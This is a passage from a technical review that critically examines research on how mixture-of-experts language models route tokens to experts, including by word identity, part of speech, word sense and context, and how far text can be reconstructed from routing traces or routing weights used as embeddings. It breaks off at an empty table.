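In layer 7, one expert came top for every occurrence of "Sunday", "Tuesday" and "Thursday" in the sample. Another came top for 98% of occurrences of "Jesus", and a third for 91% of "brother", 78% of "daughter" and 70% of "husband". Connecting words were less consistent, with 55% for "Therefore" and 46% for "So". If a word's occurrences were spread evenly across the 64 experts, each expert would come top for 1.6% of them. These are the most extreme tokens for each expert, and some may have occurred only ten times, so the typical token is probably less consistent.

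A router could group words by meaning, for example by sending words for family members to one expert, without using any context. Language models tend to give words of similar meaning similar starting vectors, so a router that responded only to those vectors could still send "brother" and "daughter" to the same expert. If the same word went to different experts when its context changed, that would be evidence that routing depends on more than the word itself.

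The developers repeated the measurement with x as the next token, the one the model is about to predict. Specialization was stronger in later layers, where it followed the next token more than the current one. The later-layer entries in the trace at the position of "United" may therefore reveal "States" better than "United".

### Part of speech

The evidence for the syntactic pattern in Mixtral came from a few examples. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested it systematically in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. They ran 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens, through six models and recorded which experts each layer used for each token. They then trained a small neural network to predict each token's part of speech, out of 15 classes, from the experts used.

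| Model | Experts chosen per layer | Accuracy from all chosen experts | Accuracy from the top expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 89% | 88% |
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 86% | 83% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 of 60 | 82% | 79% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 6 of 64 | 80% | 80% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 75% | 72% |

Part of speech can clearly be recovered from routing weights. But giving every word its most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, which is better than any of the six results, so a probe that only recognised words could have produced them all. A probe that could tell apart the noun and verb uses of words like "record" would show that routing also contains something about a word's role in the sentence, but Antoine and colleagues do not report accuracy for such words separately.

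The way they split the data also makes it easy for a probe to recognize words. They assigned individual tokens to the training and test sets, so the same words appear in both. Even two tokens from a single occurrence of "humanities" can end up in different sets. A probe can learn what the traces of "the" look like, label them as determiners, and score well on every "the" in the test set. Training on some nouns and verbs and testing on different ones would show whether the traces of nouns as a class have something in common.

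Antoine and colleagues note that their probe is never given the word's form, whereas the 91% baseline is, and they take the probe's accuracy as a sign that routers capture syntax. This difference in inputs makes the probe's accuracy more impressive, but it doesn't show whether the probe relied on information about the word itself.

The probe scored nine points lower on OLMoE than on Mixtral, although OLMoE's developers found stronger vocabulary specialization in OLMoE. A probe that only recognised words should have done better on OLMoE, so perhaps Mixtral's routing follows syntax as well as words. Or the probe may have struggled with its input, a list of expert numbers, because a network given such a list has to learn that experts 30 and 31 are no more alike than experts 30 and 5. That is harder with 64 experts than with eight, and the probe scored higher on all three models with 8 or 16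 experts per layer than on the three with 60 or 64.

Removing the first layers also reduced the probe's accuracy more than removing the last ones in three of the models (DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE). This would be expected if the probe worked by recognising words, since early hidden states are closest to the starting vectors.

### Recovering the text

Nuriyev and Kulp tried to decode text directly from routing. They ran gpt-oss-20b over 100 million tokens of web text, cut into 32-token chunks, and kept only each token's routing trace, with four experts at each of the 24 layers. They trained two decoders on these traces and tested them on 10 million other tokens.

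The simpler decoder is a three-layer neural network that receives one token's trace and predicts which of 201,088 vocabulary entries the token is. Its top prediction is right 63.1% of the time. The right token is among its top five predictions 80.3% of the time and its top ten 84.3% of the time.

This is the best evidence for the token-identity account. The network has no access to neighbouring traces, so it has to recognise each token regardless of context, and it does so for most tokens. A better decoder might recognise more, so 63.1% is a lower limit on the achievable accuracy. Not all of that accuracy comes from the trace, because the network also learns which tokens are common and can favour them when a trace is ambiguous. The short chunks may also help, since no token has more than 31 others before it and its hidden state may stay closer to the word than it would deep inside a long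 document. Nuriyev and Kulp have not established how accuracy changes over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

The second decoder is a transformer that reads all 32 traces of a chunk together. It represents a token's expert choices at each layer as a row of 32 digits, with a 1 for each of the four chosen experts and a 0 for the rest. A small network processes each row, and the decoder joins the results into one vector per token. Attention then combines information from earlier and later tokens in the chunk before the decoder predicts every token. It predicts 91.2% of tokens correctly, and the correct token is among its ten best guesses 94.8% of the time.

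The 91.2% is a fair measure of how much text one can recover from a log, but not of what one token's trace contains, because the extra 28 points come from the neighbouring tokens and from regularities of text that the decoder learned in training. For example, if a trace fits both "affect" and "effect" and the trace before it clearly belongs to "the", the decoder can choose "effect" because English rarely puts "the" before "affect".

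The traces of later tokens can also contain direct evidence about a token, because attention lets it influence their routing. The preceding token's trace may also help identify it, if late-layer routing in gpt-oss-20b correlates with the next token as it does in OLMoE. A decoder given every trace except the token's own would show how much can be inferred from the surrounding traces, but Nuriyev and Kulp do not report one.

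Much of the gain probably comes from the roughly 21% of tokens for which the per-token network had the right answer among its ten best guesses but not in first place. The second decoder also recovered tokens outside those ten guesses. It identified 91.2% of tokens correctly, while the per-token network's ten best guesses included the right answer for only 84.3%, so at least 6.9% of all tokens must have been recovered this way.

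To find out how much information the traces could hold, Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of each layer's expert choices,

H = −Σ p(S) log₂ p(S),

where p(S) is the share of tokens for which the layer chose the set of experts S. For example, a layer that sent half of all tokens to one set and a quarter to each of two others would have an entropy of 1.5 bits. These estimates are what add up to 206 bits over the 24 layers, against the ceiling of 363.

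That is 8.6 bits for the average layer, or about 380 equally likely choices. Identifying one of 201,088 vocabulary entries takes at most log₂ 201,088 = 17.6 bits, and fewer on average in real text because some tokens are much more common than others. In theory, all 24 layers together could carry nearly 12 times those 17.6 bits.

The estimated entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, almost 190 more than the word's 17.6. That leaves room for a great deal of information about context, but it doesn't show that the trace contains any, because the layers overlap. In a perfect cipher, the word would determine the entire trace, so the trace could contain no more than 17.6 bits. Each layer could still have an entropy of 8.6 bits, and the estimates would still add up to 206.

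### Predicting the experts from the word

Evidence that routing also depends on context comes from the reverse test, predicting experts from tokens. If routing depended on the token alone, knowing the token would be enough to predict its experts. Lasy and colleagues counted how often each expert ran on each vocabulary entry, then used the most frequent experts for each token as their predictions on new text. A second version also used the previous token. They compared both with their predictions from the sparse-autoencoder features of the hidden state. The scores below are F1 for gpt-oss-20b, where choosing four of the 32 experts at random would score about 0.13.

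| Predictor | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Current and previous token | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Learned features | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

At layer 4, knowing the last two tokens is nearly as good as having the learned features. At layer 12 the current token scores less than half as much as the features do. A hidden state depends only on the token and the text before it, so most of that gap presumably comes from the earlier text. Some may also come from rare tokens, for which the counts rest on few examples. (The narrow gap at layer 16 is probably misleading, because the autoencoder was least accurate there.)

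The current token is still more informative than a handful of features. When Lasy and colleagues kept only eight active features per token at layer 12, the score fell to 0.27, just below the 0.30 for the token alone. With 16 features, it rose to 0.43. A router in the middle of the network seems to respond to many weak cues, and the word is one of the more informative individual cues.

The word matters more in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b. At layer 11 of OLMoE's 16 layers, the current token scores 0.56, the last two tokens 0.63 and the learned features 0.74. Treating routing as a cipher for the word is therefore a tolerable first approximation for OLMoE but a poor one for the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b.

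Yet gpt-oss-20b is the model whose traces Nuriyev and Kulp could decode. Words can be identified well from its expert choices even though they predict those choices badly. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a text contains only "bank" and "tree", equally often, and a router has four possible expert choices, A to D. Depending on context, the router picks A or B for "bank" and C or D for "tree", with equal probability. Anyone who sees the choice then knows the word for certain, but someone who knows only the word has an even chance of guessing the choice.

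In terms of information,

I(word; trace) = H(word) − H(word | trace) = H(trace) − H(trace | word),

where the vertical bar means "once we know". In the example both differences equal one bit, 1 − 0 and 2 − 1. Accurate reconstruction shows that H(word | trace) is small. Context-independent specialization is the claim that H(trace | word) is small, and the poor scores for the current token suggest that in gpt-oss-20b it is not. A router could change a token's experts in every new context and the text would remain readable, provided that different words seldom ended up with the same trace.

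### Where in the network the word shows

Ye and colleagues found that the part of a hidden state that doesn't affect routing reveals more about token identity than the part that does, especially in the middle layers. The ability to reconstruct tokens from routing choices also seems to conflict with this finding.

But the visible part can still reveal a good deal, even if it reveals less than the blind part. Ye and colleagues also tested one layer at a time, whereas a decoder receives all 24 expert choices together and can combine weak evidence from each. If each layer halved the number of possible tokens, independently of the others, 18 layers would be enough to single out one of 201,088. In practice, the layers' information overlaps, so more would be needed, but most layers also rule out much more than half of the possibilities if even a modest part of their 8.6 bits concerns the word.

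In the table above, the current token predicts routing best at layer 4, worst at layer 12, and somewhat better again by layer 20. The gap that Ye and colleagues measured follows the same pattern. Nuriyev and Kulp measured the mutual information between expert choices at different layers. It was high among layers 1 to 7, but lower between the layers around 11 and either the early or the late ones. That would make sense if early routers mostly respond to the word and middle ones to something else, although mutual information doesn't show what the layers share.

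The two studies also measured different things, so neither result implies anything definite about the other. Ye and colleagues asked which part of a hidden state better identifies a token among the 100 most common, while Nuriyev and Kulp asked how often an entire trace identifies a token among 201,088.

Training one decoder on the early layers alone and another on the middle layers would help connect them. Nuriyev and Kulp report no reconstruction results for subsets of layers, because each subset would have required training a new decoder. A few early layers may therefore account for most of the 63.1%, but it is equally possible that the middle layers alone would do almost as well.

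## Whether routing changes when the same word means something else

Suppose a router with 32 experts sends "bank" to expert 3 in texts about money and to expert 9 in texts about rivers. A count over all occurrences of the word would show only two experts in use, which looks much like routing that ignores context. Xue and colleagues based their claim of context-independent routing on counts of this kind. They plotted single tokens and calculated the standard deviation of the routing decisions for every token that occurred more than 128 times, and they took the mostly high values as a sign that context didn't matter. But routing that depended entirely on the sense of "bank" would also give a high value, so distinguishing it from context-independent routing requires knowing what the word meant each time.

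One way to test whether a word's sense affects routing is to compare the experts chosen for it in pairs of sentences where its sense differs and in pairs where its sense is the same. The same-sense pairs show how much routing changes with context alone. Some change is almost certain, because even a small difference in context can change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen. If the different-sense pairs share fewer experts than the same-sense pairs, sense may affect routing.

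### The Word-in-Context test

Word-in-Context (WiC) is a public dataset of sentence pairs that share a target word, labelled by whether the word has the same sense in both. In *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024) used it to study routing in the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts design that sends each token to one of 8 to 128 experts in each layer. Its encoder processes the whole text at once, and its decoder works from left to right.

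Same-sense pairs tended to have more similar routing weights than different-sense pairs, but the two distributions overlapped, and some words kept similar routing even when their meaning changed. Arnold and colleagues measured the gap at each layer with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. The gap grew over the encoder's early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell slightly. It was considerably smaller at every layer of the decoder.

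The weak decoder result matters because nearly all current language models are decoders. In "the bank of the river", a decoder processes "bank" before "river", so its routing of "bank" cannot reflect a meaning that only becomes clear later.

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) asked the model to define the target word in its context, then wrote the start of its reply, ending with the target word. By that last occurrence, the model has processed the whole sentence that gives the context. The words just before it are also the same in every prompt, so if the researchers recorded the routing there, they removed the most immediate influence of neighbouring words.

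They ran about 1,000 WiC pairs through six models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Mixtral-8x7B, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick. For each pair and layer they counted the routed experts that both occurrences shared, then corrected for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts two tokens share, k the number chosen per token and N the number available. If choices were random, each of the k experts chosen for one token would have a k/N chance of also being chosen for the other, so the tokens would share k²/N experts on average. A score of 0 means chance-level overlap and 1 means identical choices. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, so random choices would share 0.25 experts on average, and a pair of tokens that shares five experts has a score of (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.61. Mixtral picks 2 of 8, and a pair that shares one expert has a score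 of 0.33.

The correction assumes that all experts are chosen equally often. If a few run on most tokens, unrelated tokens will score above 0. That inflates the scores for both kinds of pair, so the gap between them is more informative than the scores themselves.

In all six models, pairs that used a word in different senses shared fewer experts, averaged over the layers, than pairs that used it in the same sense (p < 0.001). The gap was widest in the intermediate layers, and the pattern was clearest in DeepSeek-R1.

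A p-value below 0.001 shows that the gap is unlikely to be zero, but with a thousand pairs even a very small gap can produce one. Olson and colleagues plot the average gaps on a scale from 0 to 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, a gap of 0.06 would be 0.06 × 7.75, or slightly less than half an expert out of the eight chosen at each layer. In Mixtral it would be about a tenth of an expert out of two. The gap at the middle layers is larger than these averages, but most of the overlap remains when the word's sense changes. In the WiC test, scores at individual layers range from roughly 0.4 to 1, and a score of 0.6 in DeepSeek-R1 means that about five of the eight experts are the same.

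The gap tended to grow with model size, except in Llama-4-Scout. Six models from three families aren't enough to attribute this trend to size, since the larger models also differ in training and number of experts. Results for the Llama models are also noisy from layer to layer, because these models route each token to only one expert, so a pair either matches completely or not at all.

Even this modest gap may reflect the surrounding words or topic rather than word sense. One of the paper's illustrations compares "you must carry your camping gear" with "sound carries well over water". The meaning of "carry" differs, but so do the surrounding words. Two sentences about carrying luggage are more likely to share words such as "bag", or at least a topic. If attention only added a little of each earlier word to the hidden state, same-sense pairs would have more similar routing even in a model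 with no representation of word senses. Olson and colleagues do not describe a control for shared words or topics. A stricter test would compare pairs with equal overlap in the surrounding text, for example by using "bank" for a lender and for a riverside in the same story about a flooded town.

### Different words with one meaning

The converse test changes one word and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Olson and colleagues used SWORDS, a dataset of sentences in which human annotators rated possible replacements for a word or phrase. From it they built triples of an original word, an equivalent and a word with a different meaning, such as "glorious", "splendid" and "notable" in "My last show was glorious!" In all six models, the original word shared more experts with its equivalent than with the other replacement (p < 0.0001). The average gaps were again between 0 and 0.06.

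Here the surrounding words are identical, so they can't explain the result. But a router that ignored context could also produce it, since "glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar starting vectors. Some replacements also fit their sentences poorly. In another of the paper's examples, "Will you forgive me today" becomes "Will you absolve me today" and "Will you efface me today". "Efface" is rare and barely makes sense there, so the router might choose different experts for it for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "forgive".

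The WiC result rules out routing by the word alone, and the SWORDS result rules out routing by the surrounding words alone. The router could still be responding to a blend of the word's starting vector and the words around it, with no signal specific to the word's sense. Ruling that out would require a case where the blend and the sense predict different routing, such as a pair of words that are synonyms in one sentence but not in another.

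Arnold and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They correlated the similarity of routing weights with human ratings of how similar two words are in meaning, using a dataset that gives each word a context. Most pairs in the dataset are two different words. The table shows the average correlation over the five sizes of Switch Transformer. A correlation of 1 would mean that routing ranks the pairs exactly as people do.

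| Part of the model | Words alone | Words in context |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Decoder | 0.21 | 0.23 |

In the encoder, context improved the agreement between routing and human judgement, but most of the agreement was present without it. The decoder average combines very different results. Context raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.26 with 128 experts but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.15 with 32 experts. Such large differences between otherwise similar models suggest that the decoder figures are unreliable.

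On two further datasets, which present words without context, routing in these models followed shared subject matter more than shared meaning. In the encoder, routing similarity correlated at 0.31 with ratings of general association and at 0.19 with ratings of strict similarity. "Coffee" and "cup", for example, are closely associated but not strictly similar.

### Paths through many layers

Even if a change in sense shifts only half an expert at each layer, this may add up to a clear difference over dozens of layers. Ye and colleagues therefore recorded expert paths, the sequences of top-scoring experts, for 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons marked a type in program code ("a: int"), introduced a list or statement, or separated hours from minutes.

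In their plot, each function has its own bundle of paths. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so they reordered the experts within each layer to reduce line crossings. They used the same order for all three functions, so the layout did not create the differences between the bundles.

However, the only evidence is the plot, and Ye and colleagues do not report how accurately a colon's function can be identified from its path. Language models wrote the sample texts, which may be more uniform than real ones. More importantly, the token before the colon often reveals its function. A time has a digit there ("09:30"), a type annotation has a variable name, and an introductory colon often follows a phrase such as "as follows". Lasy and colleagues found that the previous token improves predictions of which experts run, so a router that responded only to the colon and the token before it might produce much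 the same bundles. A colon in "Chapter 3: The Return" would make a good control, because it follows a digit but introduces a title.

Their second experiment covers the converse case. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that had the same top expert at every layer from 8 to 16. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion (32⁹) paths, so two tokens are unlikely to share one by chance if routing is spread out across the experts.

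Some groups contain translations of one word, such as "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, 海外 and 境外. Others are looser categories. One combines "cholesterol" and "sugar" with the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and the Chinese for blood lipids, and another contains the brand names Adidas, McDonald and Lenovo, the last in Chinese. Ye and colleagues say that thousands of groups are similarly coherent. They don't say what share of the 10 million tokens belongs to a group with more than one distinct word, so the typical path could in principle contain one word repeated many times.

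They also measured the variety of tokens within groups, using the router-visible and router-blind parts of the hidden state. At each layer they sorted the visible parts of all tokens into 32 clusters of nearby vectors, then grouped the tokens that shared a cluster at all nine layers. They repeated this for the blind part and the full hidden state, and sampled 100 of these cross-layer clusters from each. An automated scorer removed about 5% of the clusters as uninterpretable. Ten tokens sampled from each remaining cluster included, on average, 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the full state.

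So clusters in the blind part nearly always repeat one word, while those in the visible part group different words. This is better evidence than the selected examples because it comes from a random sample and includes a comparison.

The automated scores are of doubtful value. At least 95% of clusters passed in all three cases, but ten copies of one word are trivially interpretable, so passing means little for the blind part. A cluster with four different words needs a common theme to pass, so its result depends on how easily the scorer finds one. Ye and colleagues do not report how the scorer rates random groups of words, or whether people agree with its ratings.

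The unequal size of the two parts is a problem here too. Words are harder to identify from a small slice of a vector, so clusters of such slices tend to mix words, often related ones. If clusters from equally small slices of the blind part also averaged around four distinct tokens, the directions that routers use would not be special.

Even if the figure of 4.3 distinct tokens out of ten is accurate, each token appears more than twice per sample on average, so word identity still considerably shapes the visible part of the clusters. Since translations and synonyms can have similar starting vectors, the clusters do not show that context brought the words together. Only the colon experiment varies function while keeping the word the same.

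### What one example proves

Two papers use a single word to argue that context affects routing. Wang and colleagues compared expert use for "apple" in everyday and programming texts, then for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. In both comparisons, expert use differed in deep layers.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, compared the experts chosen for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Their small, purpose-built model has 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 very simple experts per layer. Within a layer, it picks experts in three successive steps, four at each step. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of experts the two tokens share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. They report an overlap of 14.3% at each of the first two steps, or one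 shared expert out of seven, and 33.3% at the third, or two out of six.

They conclude that routing is "genuinely semantic". One pair of phrases can refute the claim that a word always goes to the same experts, but it cannot show that the change in meaning was responsible, because the word immediately before "bank" changes as well. They would also need to know how many experts "bank" shares between two phrases with the same sense, such as "muddy river bank" and "steep grassy bank". If that is also one in four, the sense made no difference. When a layer has 1,024 small experts, several may do nearly the same job, and the Jaccard index counts a swap between them as a complete change even though it hardly alters the computation.

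"Apple" has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues compare two contexts without a same-sense pair, and they give no overlap figures for the word.

### Dividing routing between the word and its context

A complete answer would divide the variation in routing into a part that the word explains and a part that it doesn't. Let r be 1 when a certain expert runs on a token and 0 when it does not. Then

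Var(r) = Var(E[r | word]) + E[Var(r | word)].

The first term is how much the expert's average use differs between words. The second is how much its use varies between occurrences of the same word, and it splits into variation between senses and variation within a sense.

Suppose half the tokens in a text are "tree" and half are "bank", with the two senses of "bank" equally common. An expert runs on 90% of the financial uses of "bank", 70% of the riverside uses and none of the trees. The variance in whether it runs is 0.24. The difference between the words accounts for 0.16 of that, or 67%, and the difference between the senses accounts for 0.005, or 2%. The remaining 31% is variation within a sense. In a large sample, the 20-percentage-point gap between senses would easily be statistically significant, even though sense explains almost none of the variation in whether this expert runs.

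None of the studies above reports such a division for a real model. The closest is *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026), in which Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues compared tokens across many answers to a single request. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which chooses 8 of 256 experts at each of 40 layers, write a C function that sorts an array. Of the 851 programs they collected, 691 compiled. They grouped those that compiled to identical instructions, so programs in one group differ almost only in comments and blank lines. Then they aligned the programs and compared the experts chosen at matching positions.

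The table converts the reported Jaccard values into the approximate number of experts, out of eight, that two tokens share. If experts were chosen at random, two tokens would share 0.25 experts on average.

| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
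| 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 26 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 34 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 38 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Average over all layers | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

Having the same token raises the overlap between different programs by about five experts at the first layer, a little over two in the middle, and about three near the end. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the token dominates in the input layers and context in the middle ones. The token's dominance in the input layers is clear from the figures, but context's dominance in the middle layers is not, because even at layers 14 and 20 two occurrences of the same token share nearly twice as many experts as two different tokens do.

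The overlap between different tokens is also a poor measure of context. All the programs answer the same request, and some experts are popular throughout. At layer 14 one expert ran on 67% of all tokens, so two tokens would often share it whatever surrounded them. A comparison of programs that branched off from the same point gives a better idea. Immediately after the branch, different tokens had a Jaccard value of 0.257, and 200 tokens later it was 0.086. For identical tokens it fell from 0.578 to 0.294, which is a drop from about 5.9 shared experts to 3.6. The word stayed the same while its context drifted, and more than two of its eight experts changed. (This rests on 20 pairs of programs, and by the end only 2% of positions still had matching tokens.)

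The first column of the table shows that routing can change without any change in meaning, which complicates the tests of word sense. Between equivalent programs, which do exactly the same thing, the same token in the same line of code shares only 6.3 of its eight experts on average. Differences in comments, spacing and perhaps rounding error are enough to change the other 1.7. In DeepSeek-R1, which also chooses 8 of 256 experts, a change of word sense accounts for at most about half an expert. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but much of context's effect on routing seems to have little to do with meaning.

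Routing for the same token can still differ very clearly with context. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics problem and compared the routing when a Qwen model produced the token that ends its answer. For ten problems, fewer than 5% of the answers' nearest neighbours in routing came from a different problem, compared with about 90% expected by chance. In gpt-oss, routing at the fixed marker before the final answer separated low, medium and high reasoning effort with under 1% confusion.

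The token is the same in all these cases, so its identity cannot explain the separation. But Chen and colleagues recorded the experts that ran while the model was predicting the token, before the model had processed it, so the preceding token may differ between cases. Answers to the same problem also share numbers, symbols and vocabulary, as well as a subject. The result shows that routing at a fixed token can carry a good deal of information about the preceding text, but not that this information is about meaning.

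*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reaches a similar result for subject areas, using the neurons inside experts instead of the router's choices. It compares only tokens that occur in all 18 of its groups of texts, and attributes the remaining dependence on domain to domain-specific neurons. Only 6 to 11 vocabulary entries occur in all 18 groups, and they make up 9% to 16% of the text, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rarer words that carry most of the specific meaning.

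On these figures, the word explains most of the routing in the first layers, leaving little for sense to explain. The word's influence is weakest in the middle layers, where Lasy and colleagues' predictions from the current token were also worst in gpt-oss-20b, and it recovers somewhat towards the end. The effect of sense peaks in the same middle layers, in both the Switch encoder and the models that Olson and colleagues tested. Even there, the effect is small compared with the overlap in routing that comes from the word, and no experiment has yet separated the effect of sense from that of the neighbouring words.

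## Routing weights as text embeddings

A change in one word's sense shifts less than one expert per layer on average, but a whole text may affect routing more clearly. In a decoder, the last token can attend to all earlier tokens, so its routing weights can depend on the entire text. Li and Zhou tested whether those weights could serve as a text embedding.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine can match the question "how do I get my money back" to a page titled "Refund policy" because their embeddings are similar, although they share no words. Developers usually train a model to produce embeddings, using pairs of texts that should get similar ones. Li and Zhou (ICLR 2025) did no training and directly compared the routing weights that a mixture-of-experts model already computes.

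### The benchmark and the prompt

For their tests they used part of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of datasets for comparing embeddings.

| Task | What the embeddings are for | Datasets | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Sorting tweets by sentiment or emotion, and comments by toxicity | 3 | Accuracy |
| Clustering | Grouping newsgroup posts and medical papers by topic | 2 | V-measure (overlap between the groups and the true topics) |
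| Pair classification | Deciding whether two tweets mean the same | 2 | Average precision |
| Re-ranking | Moving duplicate questions or related papers to the top of a list | 3 | Mean average precision |
| Semantic textual similarity (STS) | Rating how similar two sentences are | 8 | Rank correlation with human ratings |
| Summarisation | Rating machine-written summaries | 1 | Rank correlation with human ratings |

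All scores are multiplied by 100. The overall score is the average of the six task scores, so the one summarisation dataset counts as much as the eight similarity datasets together. Li and Zhou also list retrieval (finding relevant passages in a large collection), one of the main uses of embeddings, but they report no scores for it.

Next-token prediction does not specifically train a model to summarise a text at its last token. After "The hotel had no free rooms", the final hidden state mostly needs to encode what could come next, such as a full stop or "until". The PromptEOL prompt addresses this by putting the text in a template: *This sentence: "[text]" means in one word:*. The best next token is then a one-word summary, so the hidden state that predicts it should reflect the text's meaning.

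The template also helps to separate meaning from token identity. Without it, two texts that both end in "rooms" may have similar early-layer routing at the last token for that reason alone. The template makes every text end in the same token, so any difference between two sets of routing weights comes from the context. That difference could still reflect which words the text contains rather than what it means.

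### From routing weights to a similarity score

Li and Zhou represent each text by its last token's routing weights from all layers (1,024 numbers in OLMoE), including the weights of experts that did not run. They compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, sim_RW, and do the same with the last token's final hidden states to get sim_HS. They then combine the two:

sim = sim_HS + α · sim_RW

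where α sets how much the routing counts.

Take a model with two layers of two experts and hidden states of two numbers. The values below are invented.

| Text | Hidden state | Routing weights, layer 1 | Routing weights, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The hotel was full" | (3, 4) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| B: "There were no free rooms" | (5, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| C: "The hotel was dull" | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |

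The hidden states give a similarity of 0.60 between A and B and 0.96 between A and C, so they wrongly place C closer to A. The routing weights give 0.99 and 0.66. With α = 1, the totals are 1.59 for B and 1.62 for C, which still ranks C first. With α = 2, they are 2.58 and 2.28, which ranks B first, so the choice of α can determine the result.

Li and Zhou also tried simply joining the hidden state and the routing weights into one long vector. In the example this gives similarities of 0.62 and 0.94, almost the same as the hidden states alone, because the hidden states are much longer vectors and dominate the cosine. They found that the weighted sum usually works better, and they present it as a way to avoid fusing two different kinds of embedding. But the two methods differ less than that suggests. If we scale both vectors to length 1, multiply the routing part by √α and then join them, the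 cosine similarity is

(sim_HS + α · sim_RW) / (1 + α)

which ranks all pairs exactly as the weighted sum does. The weighted sum is a joined vector with control over how much each part counts.

They call α a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher chooses, but don't report its value or how they chose it. Choosing the α that does best on the test data would inflate the results. They probably did not do this separately for each dataset. Setting α to 0 gives the hidden state's own ranking, so the best α for a similarity dataset could never score below the hidden state alone. But on the dataset STS15, with the prompt, OLMoE's weighted sum scores 73.81 and its hidden state 77.64. They could still have chosen a single α for its average score over the test data.

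### What the averages show

| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Joined vector | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | None | 35.36 | 35.91 | 40.03 | 43.30 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | None | 35.18 | 29.46 | 39.35 | 42.25 |
| OLMoE | None | 36.26 | 38.10 | 41.03 | 42.69 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | PromptEOL | 42.30 | 44.01 | 50.42 | 53.28 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | PromptEOL | 51.67 | 42.07 | 51.43 | 55.04 |
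| OLMoE | PromptEOL | 53.72 | 42.38 | 52.73 | 55.16 |

The weighted sum has the highest average in every row. Li and Zhou highlight its improvement over the hidden state in DeepSeekMoE, which is 22% without the prompt and 26% with it. With the prompt, the improvement is much smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE (6.5%, or 3.4 points) and OLMoE (2.7%, or 1.4 points).

Routing weights alone perform as well as the hidden state only when the hidden state performs badly. Without a prompt, routing weights score slightly higher than the hidden state in two models and about six points lower in the third. Adding the prompt raises the hidden state's average by around 17 points in both Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE, but raises the routing weights' average by only 13 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 4 in OLMoE. With the prompt, routing weights therefore score about 10 and 11 points lower than the hidden state, respectively.

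Routing weights are particularly weak at clustering, where they score 5 to 14 points below the hidden state in all six comparisons. On newsgroup posts without a prompt, Qwen1.5-MoE's routing weights score 9.7 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the true topics. Routing weights score higher than the hidden state in all six summarisation comparisons, but these use a single dataset.

The weighted sum's strong clustering results are therefore surprising. In Qwen1.5-MoE with the prompt, the hidden state scores 29.50 and the routing weights 16.74, but the weighted sum scores 38.33. The classification results are similarly puzzling, because without a prompt, nearly all of the weighted sum's gain comes from the dataset of toxic comments. In OLMoE, the hidden state scores 52.10 on that dataset, the routing weights 54.93 and the joined vector 53.51, while the weighted sum scores 64.86. On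 the other two classification datasets, the weighted sum is within two points of the hidden state in all three models.

The weighted-sum formula compares pairs of texts, but standard clustering and classification methods need a vector for each text. Li and Zhou say only that the approach can be adapted to other tasks. A suitably scaled joined vector is equivalent to the weighted sum, so either the scaling alone explains these large gaps, or Li and Zhou combined the two signals differently for these tasks.

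### A comparison with the words alone

Li and Zhou's comparison includes GloVe, a baseline that helps test whether routing weights hold more than word identity. GloVe, a 2014 method, gives each word one fixed vector, whatever its context. The benchmark represents a text by the average of its word vectors, so this baseline cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The table compares GloVe with the routing weights under PromptEOL.

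| Task | GloVe | DeepSeekMoE-16B routing | Qwen1.5-MoE routing | OLMoE routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
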